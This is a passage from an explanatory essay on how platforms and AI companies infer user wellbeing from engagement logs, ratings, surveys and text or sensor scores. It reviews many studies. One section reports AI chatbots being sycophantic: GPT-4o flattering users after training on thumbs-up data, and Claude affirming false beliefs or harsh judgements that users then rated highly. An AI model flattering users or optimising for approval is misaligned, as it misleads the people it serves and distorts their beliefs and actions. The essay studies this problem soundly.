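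Each user in the model has inconsistent preferences. An impulsive side reacts only to the next item, and a forward-looking side weighs the whole visit against other ways to spend the time. If the next item tempts the impulsive side, the user stays. Otherwise, the forward-looking side decides whether to stay. But the forward-looking side can also refuse to open the app at all.

A simplified version shows how this affects a log. In it, each visit begins with some useful minutes, each worth one unit more than the user's next best activity. After that, the feed has nothing more of value, and each further minute leaves the user half a unit worse off. With probability p, the next item tempts the user to stay another minute, so the expected number of wasted minutes is p ÷ (1 − p).

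| Useful minutes | p | Wasted minutes | Minutes in the log | Net benefit of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 19 | 29 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 4 | 29 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 24 | 34 | −2 |

The second and third rows have the same 29 minutes in the log, but one visit is worth 46 times as much as the other. Starting from the first row, a team could reach 29 minutes by making the feed more tempting or more useful, and it could not tell from total minutes which it had done. In the last row, a user who foresees the loss of two units will stop opening the app, so the log climbs from 14 to 29 to 34 minutes and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same pattern in their full model, where engagement rises steadily until users abruptly quit altogether. They conclude that higher engagement can go with higher or lower welfare, depending on which features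 of the content a platform changes to get it.

The model shows that the problem is possible, and an experiment gives an idea of its size. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tracked how about 2,000 American adults used their Android phones, focusing on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. People in one randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. People in another received a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, but were not paid to use it.

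The paid group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day, a fall of 39%. Its use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the first three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the next three. People acting only on current wants would have returned to their old level at once, so some of their earlier use must have been habit. The limit-setting tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People who spend exactly as long on an app as they want have no reason to restrict themselves. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use of these apps.

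That estimate depends on the model's assumptions and comes from volunteers during the first months of the pandemic. It also implies that more than two thirds of use has causes other than self-control problems, so minutes do carry some information about what people want. But minutes are least informative about new features, where a company most needs the information. If a feature adds ten minutes a day, the company can't tell from an average of 31% across existing use whether people want those extra minutes.

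People can also use a product deliberately and still wish that it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students what payment they would accept to deactivate an account for four weeks. If everyone else stayed on, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have all the students, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. These students log in because their friends are there and being the only one absent is worse than being present, not because their self-control lapses. A log of return visits records their choice but cannot show that the alternatives were poor.

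Some users have few alternatives for reasons unrelated to the product. Docherty and Biega trace many causes of digital distress to social and economic conditions that users do not control, and they object to treating engagement as a universal proxy for wellbeing. They also contrast engagement with clinical measures of digital addiction. One such questionnaire covers time spent on a platform, its influence on life offline and how much the person thinks about it when not using it. A product team therefore counts an extra hour as a success, while a clinician counts it as a possible symptom. The log doesn't show whether more time is good or bad, so somebody has to decide that before time spent can serve as a proxy.

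### Which actions say more than a click

Platform staff nevertheless trust some logged actions more than others. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, they broadly agreed on three patterns. Longer engagement is more informative than brief engagement, so watch time is more useful than a record that a video appeared on screen. Actions that take more effort are also more informative, so a long comment ranks above a short one, and a repost with added text ranks above a bare repost. Actions with a clear intention, such as bookmarking an item, following its creator or registering for an event, also rank high. YouTube's experience fits the first pattern. When the company stopped maximising clicks alone in 2012 and began to combine them with watch time, clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

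This order was based on long-term retention, not wellbeing. An action counted as more valuable if giving it more weight in the ranking would bring more people back. The order may partly hold for wellbeing too, because bookmarking an article or registering for an event takes some forethought and so probably reflects what the user wants in the longer term. Visit length is the weakest of the three as a guide to wellbeing, since the least useful visits in the table above were among the longest.

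The effort users put into responding is also an unreliable measure, especially in politics, because people write long comments when they are furious. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop also reported ranking political and health content differently from other content. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

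Return visits have one advantage over time spent, because the next item in a feed can prolong a visit, but users decide to come back tomorrow when they are away from the feed and have had time to judge the last visit. Building on this idea, *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) models each return as partly a short-lived effect of recent engagement and partly a lasting response to how useful past visits were, and tries to separate the two statistically. The method relies on the lasting part being utility. But habits also last, as the phone users showed when their payments ended, so a return after a month is better evidence than a long session but still reflects both usefulness and routine.

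Researchers outside Twitter have tested whether engagement on the platform at least tracks what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected about ten tweets from the top of each user's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked mainly by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Without being told which timeline each tweet came from, users answered questions about it, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it and how it made them feel.

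Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to those in the chronological timeline, by about 0.06 SD. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological timeline by 0.18 SD. The political tweets the algorithm chose were more likely to express anger (62% versus 52%) and hostility to a political out-group (46% versus 38%). Users also said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

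Ranking by engagement was therefore a little better than no ranking for most content, and worse for politics. Both differences were small, and Twitter's algorithm also used other signals, so the audit did not test engagement alone. The researchers also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. That timeline had less anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because it cut hostile posts mostly by showing fewer from the other political side. No one measured whether the 806 users were better off afterwards. The audit shows that inferring preferences from behaviour can work for some topics and fail for others, so a platform that validated its click data on cooking videos and baby photos could not assume that the result held for posts about an election.

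### Logs against memory

A log is a much better record of what people did than their recollection. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) compared the two across 106 results from earlier research. People's estimates of their own use had an average correlation of 0.38 with the logs, so they account for about 14% of the variation in logged use. Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated less, at 0.25, but this is less of a failure because they ask about loss of control and distress as well as quantity.

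If logged use had a true correlation of −0.20 with life satisfaction and people's recall errors were random, a study that relied on recall would find a correlation of only −0.20 × 0.38 ≈ −0.08. But the errors are probably not random, and shared method bias can strengthen the measured correlation instead of weakening it. A researcher who has only self-reports can't tell whether the correlation they find is too weak or too strong.

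Self-reports are more useful when they cover shorter periods. In *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity to digital trace measures*, Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues (2022) prompted adolescents several times a day to report their recent social media use. They found that these reports predicted how the adolescents felt about as well as phone logs did. The reports still measured time inaccurately, so the log is the better source for a company that wants to know how long people spent on something.

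Logs have also let researchers study amounts of use that people could not remember accurately. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) combined playing times supplied by seven games publishers with repeated questionnaires from 38,935 players. Changes in playing time had little or no effect on wellbeing in either direction, while players' reasons for playing had some connection with it. This agrees with Winbush and colleagues' findings from smartphone logs, and better measurement has mostly made the amount of use look less important.

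Even an accurate log covers only activity on the company's own products, so it omits time spent on a rival's. It also attributes everything on a shared account to one person. When a user stops using a chatbot, the company can't tell from the log whether they switched to another chatbot or went out to see friends.

### Minutes and wellbeing among Claude users

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published *Wellbeing and AI use*, the most detailed comparison so far of chatbot logs with users' wellbeing. The company surveyed 2,192 users of its AI model Claude in March, questioned 624 of them again in September and matched their answers to their logged use. It concluded that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude.

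The survey had four measures of wellbeing: life satisfaction, capabilities (how able people feel), self-knowledge and relationships. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a long account on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives most of the detailed results. On Claude.ai, the ordinary chat product, active minutes, active days, number of conversations and time since joining had almost no correlation with any of the four measures. A study of 2,192 people would detect a true correlation of 0.06 about four times in five, so the sample was large enough for the lack of correlation to be informative. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not have significantly lower wellbeing either, but that result is weaker because 1% of the sample is about 22 people.

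Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was a partial exception. People who used it for longer or on more days were slightly more satisfied with life, and those who used it for longer also felt slightly more capable. Anthropic notes that income could explain this, since better-paid people may both use Claude Code more and like their lives more. The exception also shows why a single figure for "minutes of AI use" can mislead, since an hour of programming at work counts the same as an hour of late-night conversation.

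The measure that did relate to wellbeing was intentionality, meaning whether people use AI deliberately and feel in control of it. In March, 86% of participants called their use a considered choice and 76% felt in control of how much they used AI, but 38% said they sometimes turned to it out of habit and not need. Intentionality correlated with all four measures:

| Wellbeing measure | Correlation with intentionality | Share of variation in common |
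|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capabilities | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

The comparison with minutes is not entirely fair, because intentionality and wellbeing both come from the same questionnaire. Shared method bias can raise their correlation, since some people pick high numbers whatever the question. Minutes come from a log, so this bias does not raise their correlation with wellbeing.

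Anthropic's researchers adjusted for the tendency to rate everything highly. Such an adjustment generally means comparing people who share a similar tendency, to see whether the more deliberate users among them still report higher wellbeing. After the adjustment, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but those with capabilities and life satisfaction weakened. Life satisfaction, the broadest of the four, had the smallest correlation even before the adjustment.

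The link with self-knowledge may also arise because the questions overlap. Participants counted as high in self-knowledge if they said, for instance, that they rely on their own judgement when making decisions. Someone who agrees with that will probably also agree that their use of AI is a considered choice, because the two statements describe much the same trait. The relationships result is harder to explain this way. Anthropic suggests that people who feel disconnected from others may open a chatbot by reflex when they could have asked a friend. Age may also contribute, since average intentionality rose from 3.54 out of 5 among 18- to 24-year-olds to 4.50 among people aged 65 and over.

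Of the four measures, only capabilities changed significantly between March and September. The average score fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 among 18- to 24-year-olds. Changes in Claude use did not explain the decline. If anything, participants who increased their use felt slightly more capable, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). Anthropic points out that many young people start a course or a new job in September, which might make them feel less capable. The study had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the season.

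Critics focused on the questionnaire, the follow-up and the author. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, notes that the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said that validated measures would have been fairly easy to use, and he doubted whether the results apply beyond this sample. One of the study's own findings supports the concern about the questions, since participants who said one of their skills had declined did not rate their overall capabilities significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may now count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, the score does not measure what they could do unaided.

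Only 28% of the March participants answered again in September. If people who were doing badly were less likely to reply, a stable average could hide a decline. A sample of 624 people is also small for studying groups such as the heaviest users. Anthropic has a conflict of interest, because it sells the product and benefits if heavy use is found to be harmless. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, raised this conflict but said that the results matched his own observations. The study's findings on minutes of use also agree with research on video games and smartphones, which makes them easier to believe. Anthropic also reported a fall in capabilities, which a company would be unlikely to choose to advertise.

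The weak correlations are still little help in predicting what would happen to a given user who used AI more or less. An extra hour may help some people and harm others, and these effects would cancel out in the average. Lonely people might also use a chatbot more at some times and less at others, which could hide an effect in either direction. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, although most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

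## Ratings, controls and surveys about single items

When a user presses thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, the company learns that the user disliked it, which it could not tell from minutes of use. In-product ratings and item surveys such as "Was this worth your time?" both collect this kind of judgement, perhaps equally sincerely, but raters volunteer, while the company chooses whom to survey.

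### Who presses the button

Cunningham and colleagues report that only a few percent of users at most platforms ever use the controls that affect ranking, apart from following accounts. Such low participation can distort an average. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 8,000 of them please the user. Pleased users press thumbs-up 1% of the time, and disappointed users press thumbs-down 4% of the time because annoyance is a stronger motive. The company receives 80 clicks of each kind, so approval appears to be 50% when it is really 80%. If a redesign makes the thumbs-up button easier to reach and pleased users start pressing it 2% of the time, measured approval rises to 67%, although nobody likes the answers any better. Collecting more clicks would not help, because the mix of people clicking would be the same.

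In an item survey, the company picks at random which answers to ask about. If true approval is 80% and everyone replies, a survey of 500 answers will usually measure it to within about four percentage points. Random selection prevents bias in who is asked, but users can skip the question, so there can still be bias in who replies. If disappointed users reply 20% of the time and pleased users 10%, the survey shows 67% approval instead of 80%. Companies can partly correct for this by giving more weight to replies from groups that seldom reply, such as new users or people in a certain country. They can't correct for differences missing from their records, such as a bad mood.

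Heavy users see far more posts than light users, so a survey about a random sample of the posts shown collects mostly heavy users' opinions. To find out what the typical user thinks, a company has to sample users instead, or adjust for how active they are.

Settings are also hard to interpret because most people keep the company's default. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 internal Meta document about hiding the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to turn the feature on themselves, but 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them. An analyst who saw only the first figure would conclude that hardly anyone wanted the counts hidden. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's trust in controls is therefore justified only for settings that people have changed, because an unchanged setting reveals little about what the user wants.

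Some people also report or block posts to push them down in other users' feeds, so platforms cap the influence of reports or score how much they trust each reporter. Surveys are harder to abuse because users can't choose when to receive one.

Volunteered signals, such as clicks on the X that dismisses a post, can still help a platform decide which posts to demote, even though the share of users who click the X is a poor estimate of how many are dissatisfied. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it trained a model to predict who would click the X and used those predictions in ranking, users' answers to "worth your time" improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

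### Using one trusted signal as an anchor

A platform typically trusts only one or two of its dozens of signals. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) developed a way to use one trusted signal, called an anchor, to estimate how much each of the others reveals about value. They tried it on notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. Their anchor was a "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

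The core of the method is a short calculation. Take half of all notifications as valued, which is the paper's starting assumption, and suppose that users press "See less often" on 1% of notifications. All those presses fall on the half that users do not value, so the rate within that half is 2%. Now look only at notifications that led to a reply, and suppose the rate there is 0.2%. If unvalued notifications attract presses at a rate of 2%, then unvalued notifications must make up a tenth of this group:

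share not valued = 0.2% ÷ 2% = 10%

A reply therefore implies a 90% chance that the user valued the notification. The same division works for any other behaviour, and nobody has to decide by hand how many clicks a reply is worth. The general version of the method rests on three assumptions about the anchor:

1. Users press it at different rates on things they value and things they don't, whatever else they have done.
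2. It comes last, so that pressing it does not cause any of the other behaviours.
3. Once someone presses it, it is equally strong evidence whatever that person did beforehand.

The short calculation also assumes that replying does not in itself make people more or less likely to press the button. For clicks, that turned out to be false. Users often open a notification to find out what it is and only then press "See less often", so the button is more common after a click for reasons unrelated to value. A first version of the model ignored this and treated most behaviours, clicks included, as evidence against value. Milli and colleagues then added a direct link from clicking and opening to the anchor:

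| Behaviour | Estimated chance of value, without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Turning notifications off | 0 | 0 |
| Clicking in the notifications tab | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Staying on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The model can also distinguish combinations of behaviors that fixed weights would treat alike. A long stay in the app gave a 0.91 chance of value when it followed opening a notification from the home screen, but only 0.64 when it followed a click inside the app, because those users were already on Twitter and might have stayed anyway.

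These figures are useful for comparing behaviours, but they are not literal probabilities. They depend on the assumption that users value half of all notifications. To estimate the link between clicking and the anchor, the researchers also compared notifications sent at random with those chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones. This second assumption is clearly too strict, and the researchers describe the comparison as a rough heuristic. If Twitter had trained the algorithm to get clicks, they would also be wrongly counting some of the extra clicks as evidence of value.

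The more basic limit is the anchor signal. In this model, "value" means roughly that the user did not want fewer notifications of this kind. Someone who replies in fury may not want to leave the argument, and someone who can't look away from a tweet may never think to press the button for fewer notifications. The model would count both as having valued what they saw. The method uses the anchor to interpret the other signals, so its results can be no closer to wellbeing than the anchor is.

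Choosing the anchor therefore takes research into why people press things. Milli and colleagues rejected the "favourite" button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely. A standard handbook on psychological testing lists five kinds of evidence for validity, and the researchers explain what each would mean for a platform:

- whether the recorded behaviours are rich enough to capture value at all
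- whether people act for the reasons the designers suppose
- whether the signals relate to one another as expected
- whether the measure agrees with outside measures, such as surveys
- whether users complain or leave once the platform optimises for it

The study reports results only for the third check. Even that check is lenient, because the researchers revised the model after its first results looked wrong, so the final results could be expected to look right.

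### When approval and benefit part in AI chat

A thumbs-up is a bad anchor for a chatbot if people approve of answers that harm them, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that they sometimes do. During training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them on several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. These signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April 2025 update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

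OpenAI considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while thumbs data score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs data carry a quarter of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.60. If they carry 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.68. A modest shift in weight can therefore do no visible harm on its own but, combined with other shifts, lead to the flattering answer being preferred. This fits OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial individually.

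OpenAI used thumbs data again in the A/B test that helped it decide whether to launch. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so the results were likely to look good whether or not the answers had become better for people.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much of the problem came from thumbs data rather than from the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking a launch over the qualitative concerns of a few experienced testers, even when A/B tests with many users look good.

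Anthropic has studied the same problem on a larger scale. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the person afterwards. A language model graded 1.5 million conversations, which Anthropic says came from a single week in December 2025:

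| What the conversation could distort | Example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that colleagues are conspiring against the user | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares the user's partner "toxic" | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes a message to an ex-partner, and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

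The evidence on approval comes from a different dataset of 563,612 exchanges that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, across all three types of distortion. This pattern held in every subject area, so it isn't simply a result of people rating conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

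Approval fell well below average where the transcript suggested that people had acted on the advice against their own values or had adopted a judgement that was not their own. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it instantly or should have trusted their own intuition. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people turn against bad advice once they have tried it, because Sharma and colleagues identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give low ratings. These cases would not include users who sent the message and were pleased with the result, or who regretted it and never told Claude.

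False beliefs were an exception. Users who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief still rated their conversations above average, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most kept believing it. Asking for a rating a week later might catch a message the user regrets, but it would probably miss a false belief, because the user does not know that anything has gone wrong.

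Users can be right to approve of a flagged conversation, though. In a related test, an overwhelmed user who had not eaten by one o'clock asked the chatbot to "just decide for me", and it told the user to stop working and eat something at once. The grader marked the reply down as supporting disempowerment because it gave orders, but many people would call it good advice. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results may partly reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also cannot know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

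A related test concerned preference models, which companies train on human judgements and then use to score a chatbot's replies during further training. The researchers had a language model write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. They generated 32 replies to each and had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, pick the best from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the batches grew. The preference model did not favour such replies as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but using it to pick replies did little to reduce them.

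In the rated exchanges, the share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025, while disempowerment potential became more common. A company that watched only its approval rate would have missed the second trend. Both trends may partly reflect a change in who was rating and what they chose to rate. Anthropic has since measured sycophancy directly and found it in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance and 25% of those about relationships. It used the situations that most often triggered sycophancy to create training data. Its model Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance.

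### Three survey questions compared at Meta

Surveying a random sample of chatbot users would correct for the fact that only some users choose to give ratings. But if the question appears as soon as the chatbot has replied, people still answer before they have acted on the reply, for example by sending a message or ending a relationship. Their answers then depend heavily on the question, and researchers at Meta have compared three possible questions.

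Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Retentive Relevance*. The platform showed each question at random, straight after a recommended video, whether the person had watched the video or skipped it. The researchers sampled active and less active users separately, and weighted the answers by age, region, time on the platform and level of activity to account for people who did not reply. Before launching the survey, they had eight people think aloud while answering, to check that users understood the new question about returning and could distinguish it from the other two.

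They then tested how well the answers predicted whether someone would come back and watch videos the next day. The starting point was a model that already used 28 days of the person's activity, their behaviour that day, their reactions to the video and some background facts. The researchers added the answer to one survey question at a time:

| Information in the model | Answers collected | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
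|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| How likely the user is to come back to the platform for similar posts | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. One answer to it, about one video, improved on a month of behavioural logs. Among people with little history on the platform, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

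Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that the question captures something about retention that the other two miss. It does, but the test favoured it because the outcome was whether people returned, which is what the question asks them to predict. Similarly, "Will you vote on Tuesday?" should predict turnout better than "Do you like the candidates?", but it isn't a better measure of what voters think of the candidates. If the researchers had tried to predict whether people regretted their evening on the app, the three might have ranked differently.

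The question also differs from a measure of wellbeing because it is about how likely people are to return, not whether they would be glad to. The addict in Parfit's example could truthfully answer "very likely" every morning. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only short-term return and do not establish longer-run value to users. Their outcomes did not include a wellbeing scale, so the study cannot be used to rank the three questions as proxies for wellbeing.

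The "worth your time" question added nothing here, but it was useful for another purpose. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to it when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The question's weakness may also be partly technical. Staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise said it sets a low bar, so most answers fall at the top of the scale and do little to distinguish a decent video from an excellent one. YouTube dealt with this in one survey by offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding".

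Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether a video was "worth your time" and 0.58 with answers about interests, although the shared five-point format may have raised both figures. The correlations also varied by subject. For videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself, answers about returning correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, they correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). People seem to have different reasons for wanting to return to different kinds of video, so an answer of "likely" does not always mean the same thing.

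Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of topic. Workshop participants often found that users answered very differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. Some platforms experiment with wording until the answers match a quality score they already use. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. If so, the agreement between the survey and those measures is not independent evidence for either, because Facebook chose the question to produce that agreement.

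### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Even 76,263 answers cover only a tiny fraction of the videos a large platform shows. To use surveys in ranking, a platform trains a model on the answers it has and predicts what every user would say about every item. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram have all described doing this.

For example, Meta built a model to predict how users would answer the question about returning. The researchers counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two "unlikely" answers as no, and they dropped neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. They trained the model on the platform's data about each user and video, including the predicted chance of a like or comment. The platform moves a video up the ranking if the estimated probability of a yes is above 0.76 and down if it is below 0.38. It leaves videos in between where they were.

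The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the promoted videos would get a yes, and the lower one so that about 60% of the demoted videos would get a no. Leaving aside neutral answers, about 40% of the demoted videos would therefore have made the user want to come back. In a 14-day A/B test, the new ranking raised sessions per user by only 0.03%. Negative signals changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. All of these outcomes are logs or volunteered ratings, so the test shows that people objected to fewer videos, but not whether they were better off.

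Other platforms' predictions of survey answers can be quite inaccurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real ones, though it could do better in some cases. At that level, the predictions account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in real answers. If a post's predicted score is two standard deviations above average, its real score will be about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Such predictions are accurate enough to improve a feed that chooses among thousands of posts, but they provide little information about any one user's reaction to any one post.

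Some of the gap comes from randomness in the answers, because a person might answer the same question differently an hour later. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between the predictions and people's stable opinions would be about 0.2 ÷ √0.5 ≈ 0.28. If real answers had a correlation of 0.3 with life satisfaction, and the predictions were related to life satisfaction only through those answers, the correlation between predictions and life satisfaction would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

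Predicted answers also have some of the weaknesses that surveys avoid. The model predicts largely from clicks, viewing time and similar behaviour, so creators who learn to produce that behaviour can raise their predicted scores without pleasing anyone. Several platforms also found that the same model was more accurate on some subjects than on others, and gave cats and politics as their example. Predicted answers should therefore rank below real ones, and above raw clicks only where the platform has checked them against recent answers from a random sample, separately for each kind of content.

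## Scores computed from conversations, posts and phone sensors

Platforms predict survey answers mostly from what users do. Software can also compute a score for distress, dependence or flourishing from what people write or from their phones' sensor data.

### How text becomes a score

The simplest method counts the words in a text that appear on lists of positive and negative terms, and the score is the difference between the two counts. Newer scores usually come from a language model's answer to a written question about the text.

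Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 such classifiers in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. For one of them, a model answers yes, no or unsure when asked whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". The written question is the rubric and the answers are labels. Researchers then choose a threshold for turning the labels into a verdict on a whole conversation, such as a single "yes". To check the verdicts, people label some of the same texts by hand.

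The threshold for flagging a conversation can create false differences between users. Suppose a classifier wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of messages, and one "yes" flags the conversation. It will wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and about 40% of those with fifty, so people who chat at length will look more emotionally involved even if they are not. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjusted for it in a separate analysis. For their main analysis of ChatGPT traffic, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

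If a score agrees with human raters, the software labels text much as people do. This agreement doesn't show that the writer feels what the raters infer, or that the score changes when the writer's life gets better or worse. Suppose a man tells a chatbot every night that he is too worried to sleep. Raters and the classifier agree that he sounds distressed, and his answers to a questionnaire confirm it. A month later he is doing worse, but his score has improved because he has given up on getting help and no longer mentions the problem.

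Some classifiers score the user's messages for symptoms, such as loneliness. Others score the chatbot's messages for possible causes of harm, such as flattery, and don't measure the user's state. Even if the pet-name classifier were always right, it would show only that the chatbot used a name like "honey", not how the user is doing.

### Facebook's Gross National Happiness index

Facebook built its Gross National Happiness index by counting emotional words in the status updates of about 100 million users, going back to September 2007. The index rose when positive words became more common relative to negative ones. It followed a weekly cycle and rose on national holidays. Users who were more satisfied with life used more positive words and fewer negative ones. But the holiday peaks are weak evidence of happiness, because "Happy Thanksgiving" adds a positive word whatever the writer's mood.

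Wang, Kosinski and colleagues (2012), in *Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?*, compared the index with users' ratings of their own lives. They gave the Satisfaction with Life Scale to an average of 34 Facebook users a day for a year, then averaged the answers by day, week, month, quarter and half-year. The index had no significant correlation with life satisfaction, and the coefficient was negative. Negative words were more common when average life satisfaction was higher. Wang and colleagues concluded that the index was not a valid measure of mood or wellbeing. They suggested that it might play a role in regulating mood, which could happen if people post something cheerful to lift their spirits.

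Their test was less decisive than that conclusion suggests. With 34 people a day, chance alone moves the daily average by about 0.17 SD (1 ÷ √34). If users' true average life satisfaction varied by only 0.03 SD from day to day, even a perfect index would have a correlation of only about 0.17 with the daily figures. Monthly averages, with about 1,000 answers each, would raise that correlation to about 0.7. But a year provides only twelve monthly averages, and with so few, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Life satisfaction is also steadier than mood, so the scale was a poor test of whether the index tracks mood. Still, it was up to Facebook to show that the index worked, and a weekly cycle and holiday peaks are not enough to show that.

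Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that happier people use more positive words, because their study followed a population over time, while that finding compares people with each other. Even the comparison between people has had mixed results. In later research on individual Facebook users, life satisfaction correlated with negative expressions from the previous nine to ten months, but not with older ones or with positive expressions. People have a reason to sound cheerful in status updates because their friends read them, so negative posts may be more informative than positive ones.

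### Phone sensors and change within one person

A phone can record where it is, how it moves and when its screen is on. Software reduces these records to features such as hours spent at home, number of places visited, or the longest overnight gap in screen use, which is a rough guide to sleep. Researchers ask some owners to complete a questionnaire and train a model to predict their answers from the features. The model can then score people who did not complete the questionnaire.

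A model that predicts mood from phone sensors can look accurate because it recognises individual people. If the training and test data both contain days from the same unhappy commuter, the model can learn to associate that commuter's route with low mood. A fair test uses people whose data was not used in training.

Even a model that passes this test may track differences between people but not changes within one person. Suppose a retired man averages 20 hours a day at home and rates his mood at 4 out of 10, while a student averages 12 hours and rates hers at 7. Between the two, more time at home goes with lower mood. But both may feel half a point better on days when they spend two extra hours at home, perhaps because they are resting. A model trained on the difference between them would predict lower mood on those days.

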